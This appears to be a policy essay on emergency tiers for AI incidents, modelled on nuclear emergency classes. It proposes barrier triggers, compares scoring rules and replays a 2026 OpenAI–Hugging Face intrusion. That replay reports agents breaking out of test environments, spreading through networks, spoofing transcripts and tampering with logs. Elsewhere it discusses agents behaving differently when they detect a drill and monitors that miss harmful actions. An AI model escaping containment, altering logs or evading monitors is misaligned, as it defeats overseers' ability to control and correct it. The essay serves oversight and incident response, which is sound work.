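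The emergency director's judgement is supposed to cover whatever the list has missed. That works only if the director notices a problem and recognises how serious it could become. The staff at Three Mile Island failed to do this with a fairly ordinary leak. New types of plant may also need new lists. NEI 99-01 doesn't apply to small modular reactors, because they differ too much from the large reactors whose accidents engineers wrote it to cover.

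## Observable triggers for AI emergencies, written in advance

An AI developer could write its emergency triggers in advance, as nuclear plants do. Its engineers would list the safeguards that keep an AI agent from harming outsiders, decide what someone would observe if each safeguard were failing, and assign a tier to each combination of failures. An engineer on night duty would then only have to check, for example, whether the agent had reached a computer outside its permitted list, which is much easier than estimating the harm it might do.

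### Four barriers around an AI agent

This example uses four barriers invented for illustration, not taken from an existing standard. Access limits determine which networks, files and tools the agent can use. Monitoring lets people or software track what it does. The ability to stop the agent includes switching it off and cancelling its passwords. Custody of the weights means the developer controls every copy of the model.

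Each barrier corresponds to a recommendation in the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks require, monitor them, build ways to terminate them quickly, and restrict any channel through which the weights could be copied. Japan AISI evaluates AI systems by observability and controllability, which are close to the second and third barriers.

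| Barrier | Signs that it is threatened | Signs that it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The agent has tried ten blocked routes within an hour, or holds a password that nobody gave it | The agent has read or changed something outside its permitted list |
| Monitoring | A monitor has missed a test event that engineers planted, or the agent has permission to edit its own logs | Nobody has been able to see the agent's actions for five minutes, or the agent has altered its logs |
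| Ability to stop the agent | The last stop drill failed or took place over three months ago, or the agent has started programs on computers that the developer doesn't manage | The agent is still acting two minutes after staff ordered it to stop |
| Custody of the weights | A large, unexplained transfer has left the computers that store the weights | Staff have found a copy outside the developer's control, or can't account for one they made |

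The numbers are placeholders, and a real developer would set them by testing its own systems. It could also plant a canary, a file or password placed where the agent has no reason to look. The Vanguard USA lists canaries among the detection methods the US agencies suggest. If the agent uses the planted password, it has got past its access limits, and staff can act before they know how it did so.

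Developers could easily miss the unexpected password, one of the warning signs in the table. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder points out that the agencies name four layers to monitor (the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network) but leave out identity, by which he means the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems.

The ability to stop an agent is hard to judge without a test. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent may be connected to many services, ExecutiveGov reported. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who should shut down an agent that is part of another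 company's software.

Developers can't count on the government to stop an agent for them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where it was running, and backup generators might keep it going. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own power after losing their grid supply. A plan should therefore treat the ability to stop an agent as an intact barrier only if the developer has recently stopped the agent in a drill.

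### From barrier states to tiers

Suppose the plan has three tiers, much like the hospital's. Tier one requires closer monitoring. Tier two removes the agent's access to anything it could change. Tier three suspends the model everywhere and warns governments and other companies. The rules might be:

- **Tier one:** one barrier is threatened and none is lost.
- **Tier two:** two or more barriers are threatened, or one barrier other than custody of the weights is lost.
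- **Tier three:** any two barriers are lost, or custody of the weights is lost.

If an event meets the conditions for more than one tier, the highest applies. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Access limits | Monitoring | Ability to stop | Custody of weights | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | Intact | Intact | Intact | One |
| Threatened | Threatened | Intact | Intact | Two |
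| Lost | Intact | Intact | Intact | Two |
| Intact | Lost | Intact | Threatened | Two |
| Lost | Lost | Intact | Intact | Three |
| Intact | Intact | Intact | Lost | Three |

Custody matters more than the other barriers because a thief runs the stolen copy on his own computers, where the developer can't limit, monitor or stop it. Suspending the original model doesn't affect that copy, so warning others is the more useful part of tier three in this case. If the developer has published a model's weights, custody is not a barrier, and the developer can stop only the copies it runs itself.

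Of the 81 possible combinations, 41 lead to tier three, whereas only four of the 27 combinations in the nuclear scheme lead to a general emergency. Custody of the weights is lost in 27 of the 41. A top tier that is easier to reach makes some sense because staff can usually reverse a suspension more easily than an evacuation. A planner who thought suspension was too disruptive could require three losses instead of two.

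The rule would have correctly placed the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in tier two, because the agent ran commands on a government server it had no permission to control. But OpenAI discovered the access only about eight weeks later, so nobody would have known to apply the rule before then.

A worse problem is that the rules would assign no tier to the hospital example, because all four barriers were intact while 4,000 patients' records were wrong. The agent had permission to edit the records, staff could switch it off within minutes, and nobody had stolen the model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also had permission to run deletion commands. Reactor fuel can do its job without leaving its metal cladding, but an AI agent is useful largely because it can change things outside itself. It can do serious damage with the access it needs for its work.

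An AI plan therefore also needs harm thresholds, like the dose thresholds at nuclear plants. One such threshold might be more than 100 altered patient records with no clean copy. It would put the hospital's agent in an emergency tier even though no barrier had failed.

### Scoring and shutdown in the US practices

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the October practices as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where developers test AI models. Two of the recommendations closely resemble the nuclear method. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each developer to write a policy with "intended responses to defined scenarios" and to build systems that can carry out those responses automatically. They also ask for clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents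 and near misses.

The agencies leave the scores to future work. They mention two factors that affect severity, what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, but they set no thresholds for either. Two developers could both follow the guidance and score the same event very differently, which would make their reports hard for an official to compare.

The US agencies could set common tiers and conditions, as the NRC did in 1980, and each developer would match them to its own monitors. At present each developer also has to design the tiers.

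The agencies' recommendations on shutdown are more specific. According to The Vanguard USA, they call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. The provision on monitors resembles the rule for boiling-water reactors, whose operators assume the worst if they can't determine the water level. The developer still has to decide how long a monitor can be down before the policy applies, and how much to shut down. According to National Law Review's summary, developers should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, which may be much narrower than suspending a model for every customer.

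A monitor that an agent has disabled is more alarming than one that has broken on its own. The illustrative rules account for this by counting lost barriers, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended. If a server crashes, only monitoring is lost, and the agent goes to tier two. If the agent has altered its logs, it has also got past the access limits that should have protected them, so two barriers are lost and the agent goes to tier three.

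Responders may not know at first whether a crash or tampering caused an outage. If crashes cause 99 of every 100 outages, suspending the model after every outage would be needless 99 times out of 100. Removing the agent's access until someone has checked the server is much less disruptive, so the developer can do it every time.

### Triggers that need no case count

The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new kinds of influenza in people. Doctors eradicated smallpox decades ago, so a new case would suggest that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or that someone had released it. Health officials would learn little of importance by waiting for a second case, and the virus could spread while they waited.

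An always-escalate trigger applies the same reasoning to an emergency tier. Responders raise the tier as soon as they observe the condition, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The earlier rule for weighing the two errors can justify this. If missing a real emergency would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, a probability above 0.1% is enough to act on. The probability that the theft of a very capable model's weights would lead to serious harm may well be higher than that, even though responders can't estimate it exactly.

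Responders still need to confirm the condition itself. Suppose one in ten million conversations with a chatbot gives someone real help with a biological weapon. An automatic filter catches that conversation but also flags one in every 100,000 harmless ones, or about 100 in every ten million. If each flag raised the tier, about 99% of the escalations would be mistaken. If the trigger required an expert to read the conversation and confirm that the help was real, experts would read about 101 conversations and the developer would escalate once. Health officials similarly send a sample to a laboratory before reporting smallpox.

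Gomez and colleagues include three such triggers in their scheme for international escalation: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or a developer loses control of its system. The third is the hardest to observe, because "loss of control" describes a situation without specifying a sign that responders can look for. The illustrative barriers provide one, since an agent still acting two minutes after an order to stop is out of its developer's control for the time being.

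### Eight criteria in order

The three triggers are part of a longer sequence. Gomez and her co-authors began with 27 possible criteria and kept those that mattered to the decision, had precedents in other fields, and could be assessed with the limited information available during an incident. They combined some of the others and discarded the rest, which left eight. Responders consider them in this order:

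| Criterion | What responders ask |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the event, and how confident are they? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Does one of the three triggers apply? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they should assess them together? |
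| 5. Harm | Is there harm of a recognised kind, and does it score at least 4 on a five-point severity scale? |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing the event require countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Would permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that also affects other systems or countries? |

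Responders discard any event that fails either of the first two criteria. Of the rest, they escalate those that meet the third criterion or cause harm that scores 4 or 5 and crosses borders. Less severe events can lead to an alert if they matter to other countries or count as near misses. The remaining events need no international response.

The fourth criterion comes before the fifth so that responders group related cases, such as the Grok images, before they score the harm.

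Gomez's team treats the number of people affected as part of severity, not as one of the eight criteria, and counts the number of countries under the sixth criterion. The team excluded the system's autonomy and the novelty of the event because neither justifies escalation by itself.

These choices suit a scheme that decides whether countries need to coordinate, but they would suit a developer less well. A disaster in one country that local authorities could contain might not qualify for international escalation, yet the developer should still act on it. A company that adopted the sequence would have to change the sixth and seventh criteria, perhaps by asking whether the event could reach other customers.

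### How the scheme did on ten incidents

Gomez and her co-authors tested the scheme by walking through ten incidents, a method they adapted from cybersecurity tabletop exercises. For each incident, they asked whether the scheme would have escalated it, at which criterion, and on what evidence at different times. They then changed some facts, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from developers, to see when the result would change.

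The incidents were chosen to cover the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They also cover newer problems such as interactions among many agents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; the Pravda network's attempt to plant disinformation in AI training data |
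| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a future school shooter |

The scheme worked best when one event caused severe harm and the AI system's part in it was clear. The espionage case went straight to escalation. The sixth and seventh criteria helped with the Russian campaigns, because the harm crossed borders and was hard to reverse. In the related Pravda case, a network of more than 280 websites published disinformation so that AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

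The near-miss criterion was also useful because it triggered the alert for Moltbook's exposed database. The exposure caused only modest harm, but security researchers had reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes.

The other alert, for the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, is more debatable. An agent might reasonably count as out of control if it acts against a stranger and nobody can find its operator. But if every such agent met the third criterion, the scheme would give an insulting blog post the same urgency as the theft of a model. The scheme needs a clearer test for loss of control, probably one based on what the agent could do next.

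Gomez and her co-authors made two of their five escalations, for the Grok images and the psychological harm, on their own judgement of the combined harm, although neither case scored above 3 on the written scale. Responders who followed the scale strictly would presumably have issued alerts in both cases, for a total of three escalations and four alerts. In an emergency, a company that wanted to avoid escalation could insist on the strict reading.

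The test can't establish how often the scheme would be wrong. Gomez and her colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently, so they suggest exercises with a wider range of participants. The same team wrote and applied the criteria, and no independent panel had decided the right answers beforehand. Even if all ten results were correct, a scheme that misjudged one incident in four would get ten random cases all right about 6% of the time. The ten cases were also well-known incidents, so the test reveals little about how many ordinary faults would cause false alarms.

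### Harm that the developer cannot see

The walkthrough also exposed a weakness in laws that require a report only when an AI system is confirmed to have led to harm. Suppose a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer can read the conversation but learns nothing more after the user logs off. Weeks later, doctors in another country treat the victims without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Neither the developer nor the doctors have enough evidence to show that the AI system led to harm. Someone may eventually connect the conversation to the injuries, but only after the attack is over.

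Gomez and colleagues found a harm requirement in both laws they examined. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

One trigger in SB 53 applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, and it does not depend on confirmed harm. The developer is well placed to notice this because the deception happens inside its own systems and targets its own staff or software.

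The exception does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first limit is sensible, because without it a careful developer would have to report the results of its own safety tests. The second requires a judgement that people could argue about for weeks. Deception is also hard to establish from a log. A developer could make the exception easier to apply by listing observable examples in advance, such as an agent that deletes records of its own actions or reports that it has stopped when it hasn't.

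In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the project, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping how each kind of incident develops and who can observe each stage. A trigger should then depend on a stage that the people who must act can see. In the nerve agent example, the developer can see the conversation and the doctors can see the poisoning.

Planners need data and clear definitions before they can write a threshold. For example, before a developer can set a threshold for losing custody of a model's weights, it needs records of what leaves its storage computers. It also needs a definition of a copy, since a thief might take only part of the model, or an employee might move a slightly altered version to a personal laptop. Gomez's team found similar gaps in data and definitions behind many of the failures in its test.

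### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nobody has a list of accident sequences for AI agents like the one engineers have built up for reactors. Few planners would have thought to include an agent that sends the police a fabricated tip, as one of Anthropic's agents did in Philadelphia. The "defined scenarios" in a developer's policy will therefore leave out many things that can go wrong.

Barrier triggers reduce this problem because they don't require planners to foresee the whole sequence. If an agent gets outside its permitted network, the trigger applies whether the agent guessed a password or exploited an unknown fault. But planners still have to choose the right barriers. The hospital's agent caused harm without crossing any of the four, and an agent that persuades an employee to act on its behalf might also cross none.

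AI barriers may fail together more easily than a reactor's do. Someone with an administrator's password might be able to widen an agent's access, switch off its monitors and block the stop command within a minute. Two barriers that each fail on one day in 100 would both fail on the same day once in 10,000 days if their failures were independent, but could do so as often as once in 100 days if one password controlled both. Developers can reduce the danger by giving a different person control of each barrier.

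AI monitors are also less reliable than water gauges. Ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorized actions by an agent, according to ExecutiveGov. National Law Review reports that the US practices advise developers to treat a model's output as possibly containing an attack on the monitor that reads it, a risk that doesn't arise with a gauge. A second monitor helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but they might still miss nearly 10% if they relied on the same incomplete log.

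An AI system may behave differently during a drill if it can tell that someone is testing or watching it. An agent that stops promptly in every drill might not do so when it is close to finishing a task and sees no sign of a test. Developers could make drills look more like ordinary work and run them without warning, but a capable model might still recognise them.

Agents can also act much faster than reactors fail. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 450 in the 15 minutes that nuclear operators have to declare an emergency. Existing response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to a NIST report quoted by MeriTalk. Software could apply the lower tiers automatically, since needlessly pausing one agent does little harm. People would still need to decide whether to order a suspension that could shut down services in 601 hospitals.

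The nuclear scheme suggests a partial reply to these objections. Its emergency director can classify events that match no EAL, and a similar judgement clause for AI would cover some of the events that nobody foresaw. The clause would probably work less well for AI than at a nuclear plant, because few people have managed an AI emergency. The person in charge at a developer may also work for the company that would lose money from a shutdown.

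Treating a monitor's visible failure as a trigger covers some of the remaining cases. It doesn't help when a monitor appears to be working but misses the harmful actions.

Developers can look for hidden failures by planting harmless forbidden actions at random times and checking whether the monitor reports them. If a monitor misses 10% of such actions, there is about an 88% chance that it will miss at least one of 20 planted ones, which would expose the weakness. The test would not expose the weakness if the real agent misbehaves in ways unlike the planted actions or has learned to recognise them.

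## Combining the criteria, and lowering a tier

When a developer uses several triggers, they will sometimes indicate different tiers. At the hospital, severity indicated tier three and spread indicated tier one. A plan therefore needs a rule for choosing one tier, and a way to decide when the danger has eased enough to lower it.

### Five rules and three incidents

Suppose responders score events from 1 to 5 on severity, spread and the strength of the evidence that an AI system was the cause. Three events arrive on the same morning:

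- **A (5, 1, 2):** Several patients have died at one clinic after receiving the wrong insulin doses. An AI agent had access to the dosing records, but so did many of the staff.
- **B (1, 5, 5):** A chatbot has put the wrong date on letters for millions of users, and its logs leave no doubt about it.
- **C (3, 3, 3):** Customers of several dozen companies have lost modest sums, and an AI agent is about as likely as not to be responsible.

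Three of the five rules need only simple arithmetic:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score decides | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lowest score decides, so all must be high | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of the three scores | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Nuclear plants follow the first rule when they declare the highest class that any condition supports. Under this rule, the deaths at the clinic are sure to get a high rating, but the wrong dates get one just as high. Each extra criterion also adds another chance of rating an event too high. If responders badly overestimate each of the three scores 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 27% of events will have at least one score that is far too high.

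The WHO's new "pandemic emergency" resembles the second rule, since a disease has to meet all four tests. That keeps the top level rare. But in the example, the rule ranks C first and gives the deaths at the clinic the lowest possible rating. A and B fail for opposite reasons, which the final score of 1 doesn't show.

With the mean, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, so B outranks A even though B is trivial and A has killed people. Planners can correct this with a weighted sum that gives severity more weight. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once severity has about 47% of the total. At 60%, A scores 3.6, C scores 3.0 and B scores 2.6. The order is better, but 3.6 still looks middling for several deaths.

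Adding scores would make more sense if the scales were designed for it. Suppose each step in severity meant ten times as much harm per person, and each step in spread meant ten times as many people. Adding the two scores would then amount to multiplying the harm per person by the number of people, which gives the total harm. The three events would tie, because severity and spread add up to 6 for each of them. But few five-point scales have such regular steps. The strength of the evidence doesn't belong in the total, because being certain that a chatbot printed the wrong date doesn't make the date more harmful.

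Software can make this choice look like a technical detail. Oracle's *Risk Scoring Method Description* says users of the company's project-planning software can rate a risk by its highest or average impact. For the three events here, that setting would decide whether A ties with B or comes last.

The fourth rule is a two-way matrix, in which planners choose a tier for each pair of scores. This one uses severity and spread:

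| | Spread 1–2 | Spread 3 | Spread 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 1–2** | Tier one | Tier one | Tier one |
| **Severity 3** | Tier one | Tier two | Tier two |
| **Severity 4–5** | Tier two | Tier three | Tier three |

A and C go to tier two and B to tier one. A trivial event cannot rise above tier one, however far it spreads, because the planners filled in the top row that way. Anyone who disagrees can point to a particular cell. Some governments already use matrices for cyberattacks. According to *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Canada combines the degree of harm with its scope, and Australia combines the effect of an attack with the importance of the organisation it hits.

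A matrix becomes unwieldy with more criteria. Two five-point scales need 25 cells, but three need 125, and few planners would think carefully about every cell. That is a reason to leave strength of evidence out of the matrix and use it to choose between measures.

The last rule is a sequence of gates, like the one Gomez and colleagues designed for international escalation. Suppose the first gate drops any event with an evidence score below 3. The second sends any remaining event with a severity of 4 or more to tier three, the third sends events that score at least 3 on both severity and spread to tier two, and the rest go to tier one. C reaches tier two and B tier one, but the first gate drops A. If responders checked severity before evidence, A would go to tier three, so the order of the gates can matter as much as the thresholds.

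Gates work well when each one leads to an instruction. CISA assigns software vulnerabilities to categories such as "Attend", which means fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act", which means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. A matrix of severity and spread seems to me the most usable of the five rules for an AI emergency plan, provided the always-escalate triggers come first. Someone on night duty can read it in seconds, and using it doesn't require equating a death with some number of wrong dates.

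### The American scoring system for cyber incidents

CISA uses a weighted sum to rate cyber incidents. Its National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) has eight categories, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe:

| Category | What analysts consider |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | How badly the incident affects the organisation's services |
| Information impact | What kind of information the organisation has lost, or may have lost |
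| Recoverability | How much time and help recovery will take, and whether it is possible |
| Location of observed activity | How close the activity came to critical and safety systems |
| Observed activity | What the intruder did |
| Actor characterization | What type of actor was involved, if known |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors depend on the affected one |
| Potential impact | What would happen nationally if the organisation lost all service |

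*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that analysts multiply the score for each answer by the weight of its category, then add the results to get a number from 0 to 100. This number determines a priority level.

Most of the eight categories concern actual or potential severity. Recoverability has its own category, which it lacks in the AI scales. Agencies must also report an incident's spread, measured by the number of systems, records and users affected, but that count is not one of the categories.

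The actor's identity is one of eight categories, and CISA's analysts assess it, so the organisation that reports an incident doesn't have to supply it. A federal agency must report within an hour of identifying an incident, even if it doesn't know the cause, and CISA returns a rating within another hour. CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process to speed up the first notification. AI responders could do the same, since they too will rarely know the cause in the first two hours.

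A weighted sum has to give a missing answer some value, though. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of the calculator, counts an unanswered category as zero and warns that the score will be inaccurate until every category is answered. Scoring A's unknown cause as zero would lower A's mean from 2.7 to 2.0, while leaving the category out would raise it to 3.0. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, operators who can't determine the water level assume the worst. The demo's weights are examples that differ from CISA's own, so outsiders can't use them to work out how much CISA counts the actor's identity.

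The attacker's identity also means something different for AI. The framework CSIS proposes for South Korea gives its highest intent score to state-sponsored groups and other organised attackers with political or economic goals, and its lowest to unintentional actors with no clear objective. The July intrusion into Hugging Face would probably score low, because an employee there said the agent that broke in "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). A low score makes sense for diplomats deciding whom to punish. But for the developer, an agent that breaks into another company without instructions may be more worrying than a criminal who breaks in, because every copy of the model might do the same.

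The scores correspond to the levels of the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema:

| Level | Colour | Definition in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | White or blue | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential (white), or highly unlikely to affect the country (blue) |
| 1, low | Green | Unlikely to affect public safety, security, the economy or similar interests |
| 2, medium | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3, high | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
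| 4, severe | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on them |
| 5, emergency | Black | An imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the government or American lives |

These definitions mix how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The main change from green to orange is in likelihood, from "unlikely" to "likely", while the main change from orange to red is in the size of the impact. White, the lowest level, covers both a confirmed incident that doesn't matter and an unsubstantiated report of one that might matter a great deal. Such a report needs urgent investigation, but the shared colour doesn't indicate this.

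Officials can choose a different level from the one the arithmetic gives. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, calls the schema a "qualitative baseline" for discussion. Federal agencies agree on the level by consensus, and if they can't agree, the National Security Council decides. At level 2 the government may use some of its arrangements for coordinating a response, and from level 3 up it usually uses all of them.

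That makes the line between 2 and 3 the most important on the scale. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, published by the US Army War College, examined three cyber incidents. Two had nationwide effects but fell short of the threshold for a "significant" incident, which badly hampered coordination. CSIS says that NCISS also works poorly for several related incidents at once, because analysts must rely on their own judgement instead of set criteria. A fault in a widely used AI model could easily cause incidents of that kind.

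In November 2026, Newsweek reported that the United States had plans for a catastrophic "black" cyberattack, the top level of this scale, and the Greek news site ot.gr relayed the story. The plans were those in CISA's draft of December 2024, on which public comment closed in February 2025. The draft updated a 2016 plan, and the colours go back to a directive that President Obama issued in July 2016. Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) already gave the definition of black. CISA states that the draft is not a step-by-step manual.

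### Replaying the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is useful for comparing criteria because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for what its agents did and what its staff noticed.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages it wasn't supposed to and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests of the models then resumed. The leaders handling the incident didn't know how the agents had been communicating or what that implied. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

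The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents were also gaining access to more of OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July it concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned this when it contacted Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they no longer worked.

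OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the incident on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On 26 August it published a technical report, along with an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

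To compare the criteria, suppose OpenAI had used a three-tier plan with these triggers:

| Criterion | Tier one | Tier two | Tier three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Disruption that the developer can repair itself | Confirmed breach of another organisation's private systems | Deaths, or lasting damage to an essential service |
| Spread | One outside organisation affected | Two to nine | Ten or more |
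| Attribution confidence | At least a 5% chance that an AI agent acted uninstructed | At least 50% | At least 95% |

The fourth trigger is the set of barrier rules from the earlier illustration, which depend on access limits, monitoring, the ability to stop the agent and custody of the weights. The next table gives the tier that a responder at OpenAI could have justified on each date, based on what the company's incident leaders knew and what Hugging Face had published. The table is an original illustration with invented thresholds, and neither company rated the intrusion this way.

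| Date | Severity | Spread | Attribution confidence | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July: security incident opened | One | None | One | One, or two if the leaders had known what the other team saw in May |
| 11–13 July: main intrusion | None | None | None | None |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Two | One | One | None, because nobody knew whose agent it was |
| 20 July: OpenAI finds the link | Two | One | Two | Two |
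| 28 July: four other services named | Two | Two | Three | Two |
| 26 August: both reports | Two | Two | Three | Two, or three if spoofed transcripts count as altered logs |

During the intrusion, OpenAI would not have declared an emergency under any of the criteria, whatever rule it used to combine them. It had reopened the tests and didn't know that the agents were attacking anyone.

The best chance to act came earlier, in May, when the barrier rules would have counted the unauthorized internet access as a lost barrier even though nobody had yet been harmed. Under tier two, the agents would have lost access to anything they could change. If that tier had still been in force on 8 July, the tests could not have resumed as they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments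 and failed to act on them.

This is weaker evidence for barrier triggers than it looks. After an event, anyone can write a trigger that would have caught it, and the illustrative barriers were written after the intrusion. Nobody has counted how many harmless test runs would have met the same conditions. The team that saw the activity in May would also have needed to report it to the people who set the tier, and a better threshold wouldn't have ensured that.

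On 16 July the incident's severity made the level clear, but that was of limited use because no one knew which model to restrict. Every developer running agents on cyber tasks could still have searched its own logs that day, with little effort, on the small chance that the agent was its own. OpenAI's agents remained active in its network for another three days, so an early search might have cut the incident short.

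By 20 July the highest-score rule gave tier two, while the lowest-score rule gave tier one because Hugging Face was the only outside victim then known. The barrier column for that date also depends on the wording of the rules. The agents had broken their access limits, and OpenAI's monitors had missed the intrusion for a week. If the rules count the monitors as threatened after a failure that serious, the result is tier two, but if they count them as lost, two barriers are gone and the result is tier three. A developer should settle such points before an emergency.

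The counts published in August hardly change the tiers, because severity depended on the breach and spread on the number of organisations. A plan that counted misbehaving agents instead would have given a very different result, since about 58% of the agents on the channel took part. But nobody had that figure until more than five weeks after the tests stopped. It also leaves out most of the later activity inside OpenAI, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a window that starts earlier, on 26 June, but also ends on 13 July.

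Some barriers were down before the incident because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards of its public products, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A barrier plan should therefore count any safeguard that staff have switched off for a test as lost, and start the test at the corresponding tier. That would make many tests of dangerous capabilities slower and more expensive, but an escape is most likely to do harm in these tests.

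### Why silence is poor evidence of safety

OpenAI's first response in July ended too soon. The outage was over, the security team had closed the route it knew about, and the visible harm had stopped, but the agents found another way out the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The visible harm stopped again when Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but agents were still active elsewhere.

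A rise in reported harm is usually good evidence that something is wrong, but a fall can mean that the danger has passed, that the monitors have failed, or that the agents have moved somewhere nobody is looking. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that an agent is still misbehaving, and they have a working monitor that would detect the misbehavior on 90% of days and gives no false alarms. After one day without an alert, the chance that the agent is still misbehaving falls to about 9%, and after two it falls to about 1%.

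Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the monitor is blind. After one quiet day, the chance that the agent is still misbehaving is about 35%. More quiet days can never bring it below one in three, because a blind monitor stays silent whether or not the agent is misbehaving. Responders would learn almost nothing by waiting a month, and much more by testing the monitor with planted actions.

The logs may be wrong, so an investigator who relied on them alone could be misled. According to noze, about 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

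Emergency measures also keep people from getting the evidence they need to lift them. If a hospital has suspended its agent, the agent can't corrupt any records. A week without corrupted records therefore shows that the suspension works, but not that the agent would leave the records intact if someone switched it back on.

Responders should not demand near certainty before they lower a tier, because the cost rule applies to keeping a measure as well as to starting one. Raising and lowering a tier need different tests because they depend on different observations. A single credible sign of danger can justify raising the tier, but lowering it requires someone to have looked for danger with tools that would have found it if it were there.

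### What to check before lowering a tier

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA contain the most specific American advice on restarting AI agents after an incident. According to National Law Review, developers should do the following:

- rebuild the system from copies of the model, its software and its settings that they have verified
- patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
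- test that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work
- check whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains

The agencies also advise investigators to check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure. This matters when agents share a model, because a fault in the model may still be active elsewhere.

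The replay is a good test because it has a clear result. If the new controls let the old incident happen again, the tier should stay where it is. But passing the test shows only that one path is closed. OpenAI closed the path it knew about in early July, and the agents found a different one. A developer should therefore also let people who didn't design the new controls try to break them.

If an incident happens during training, resuming from the wrong point could reinforce what caused it, because a model learns from the behaviour that earns it a high score. Resuming there might also teach the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect. The agencies advise developers to design recovery to avoid both.

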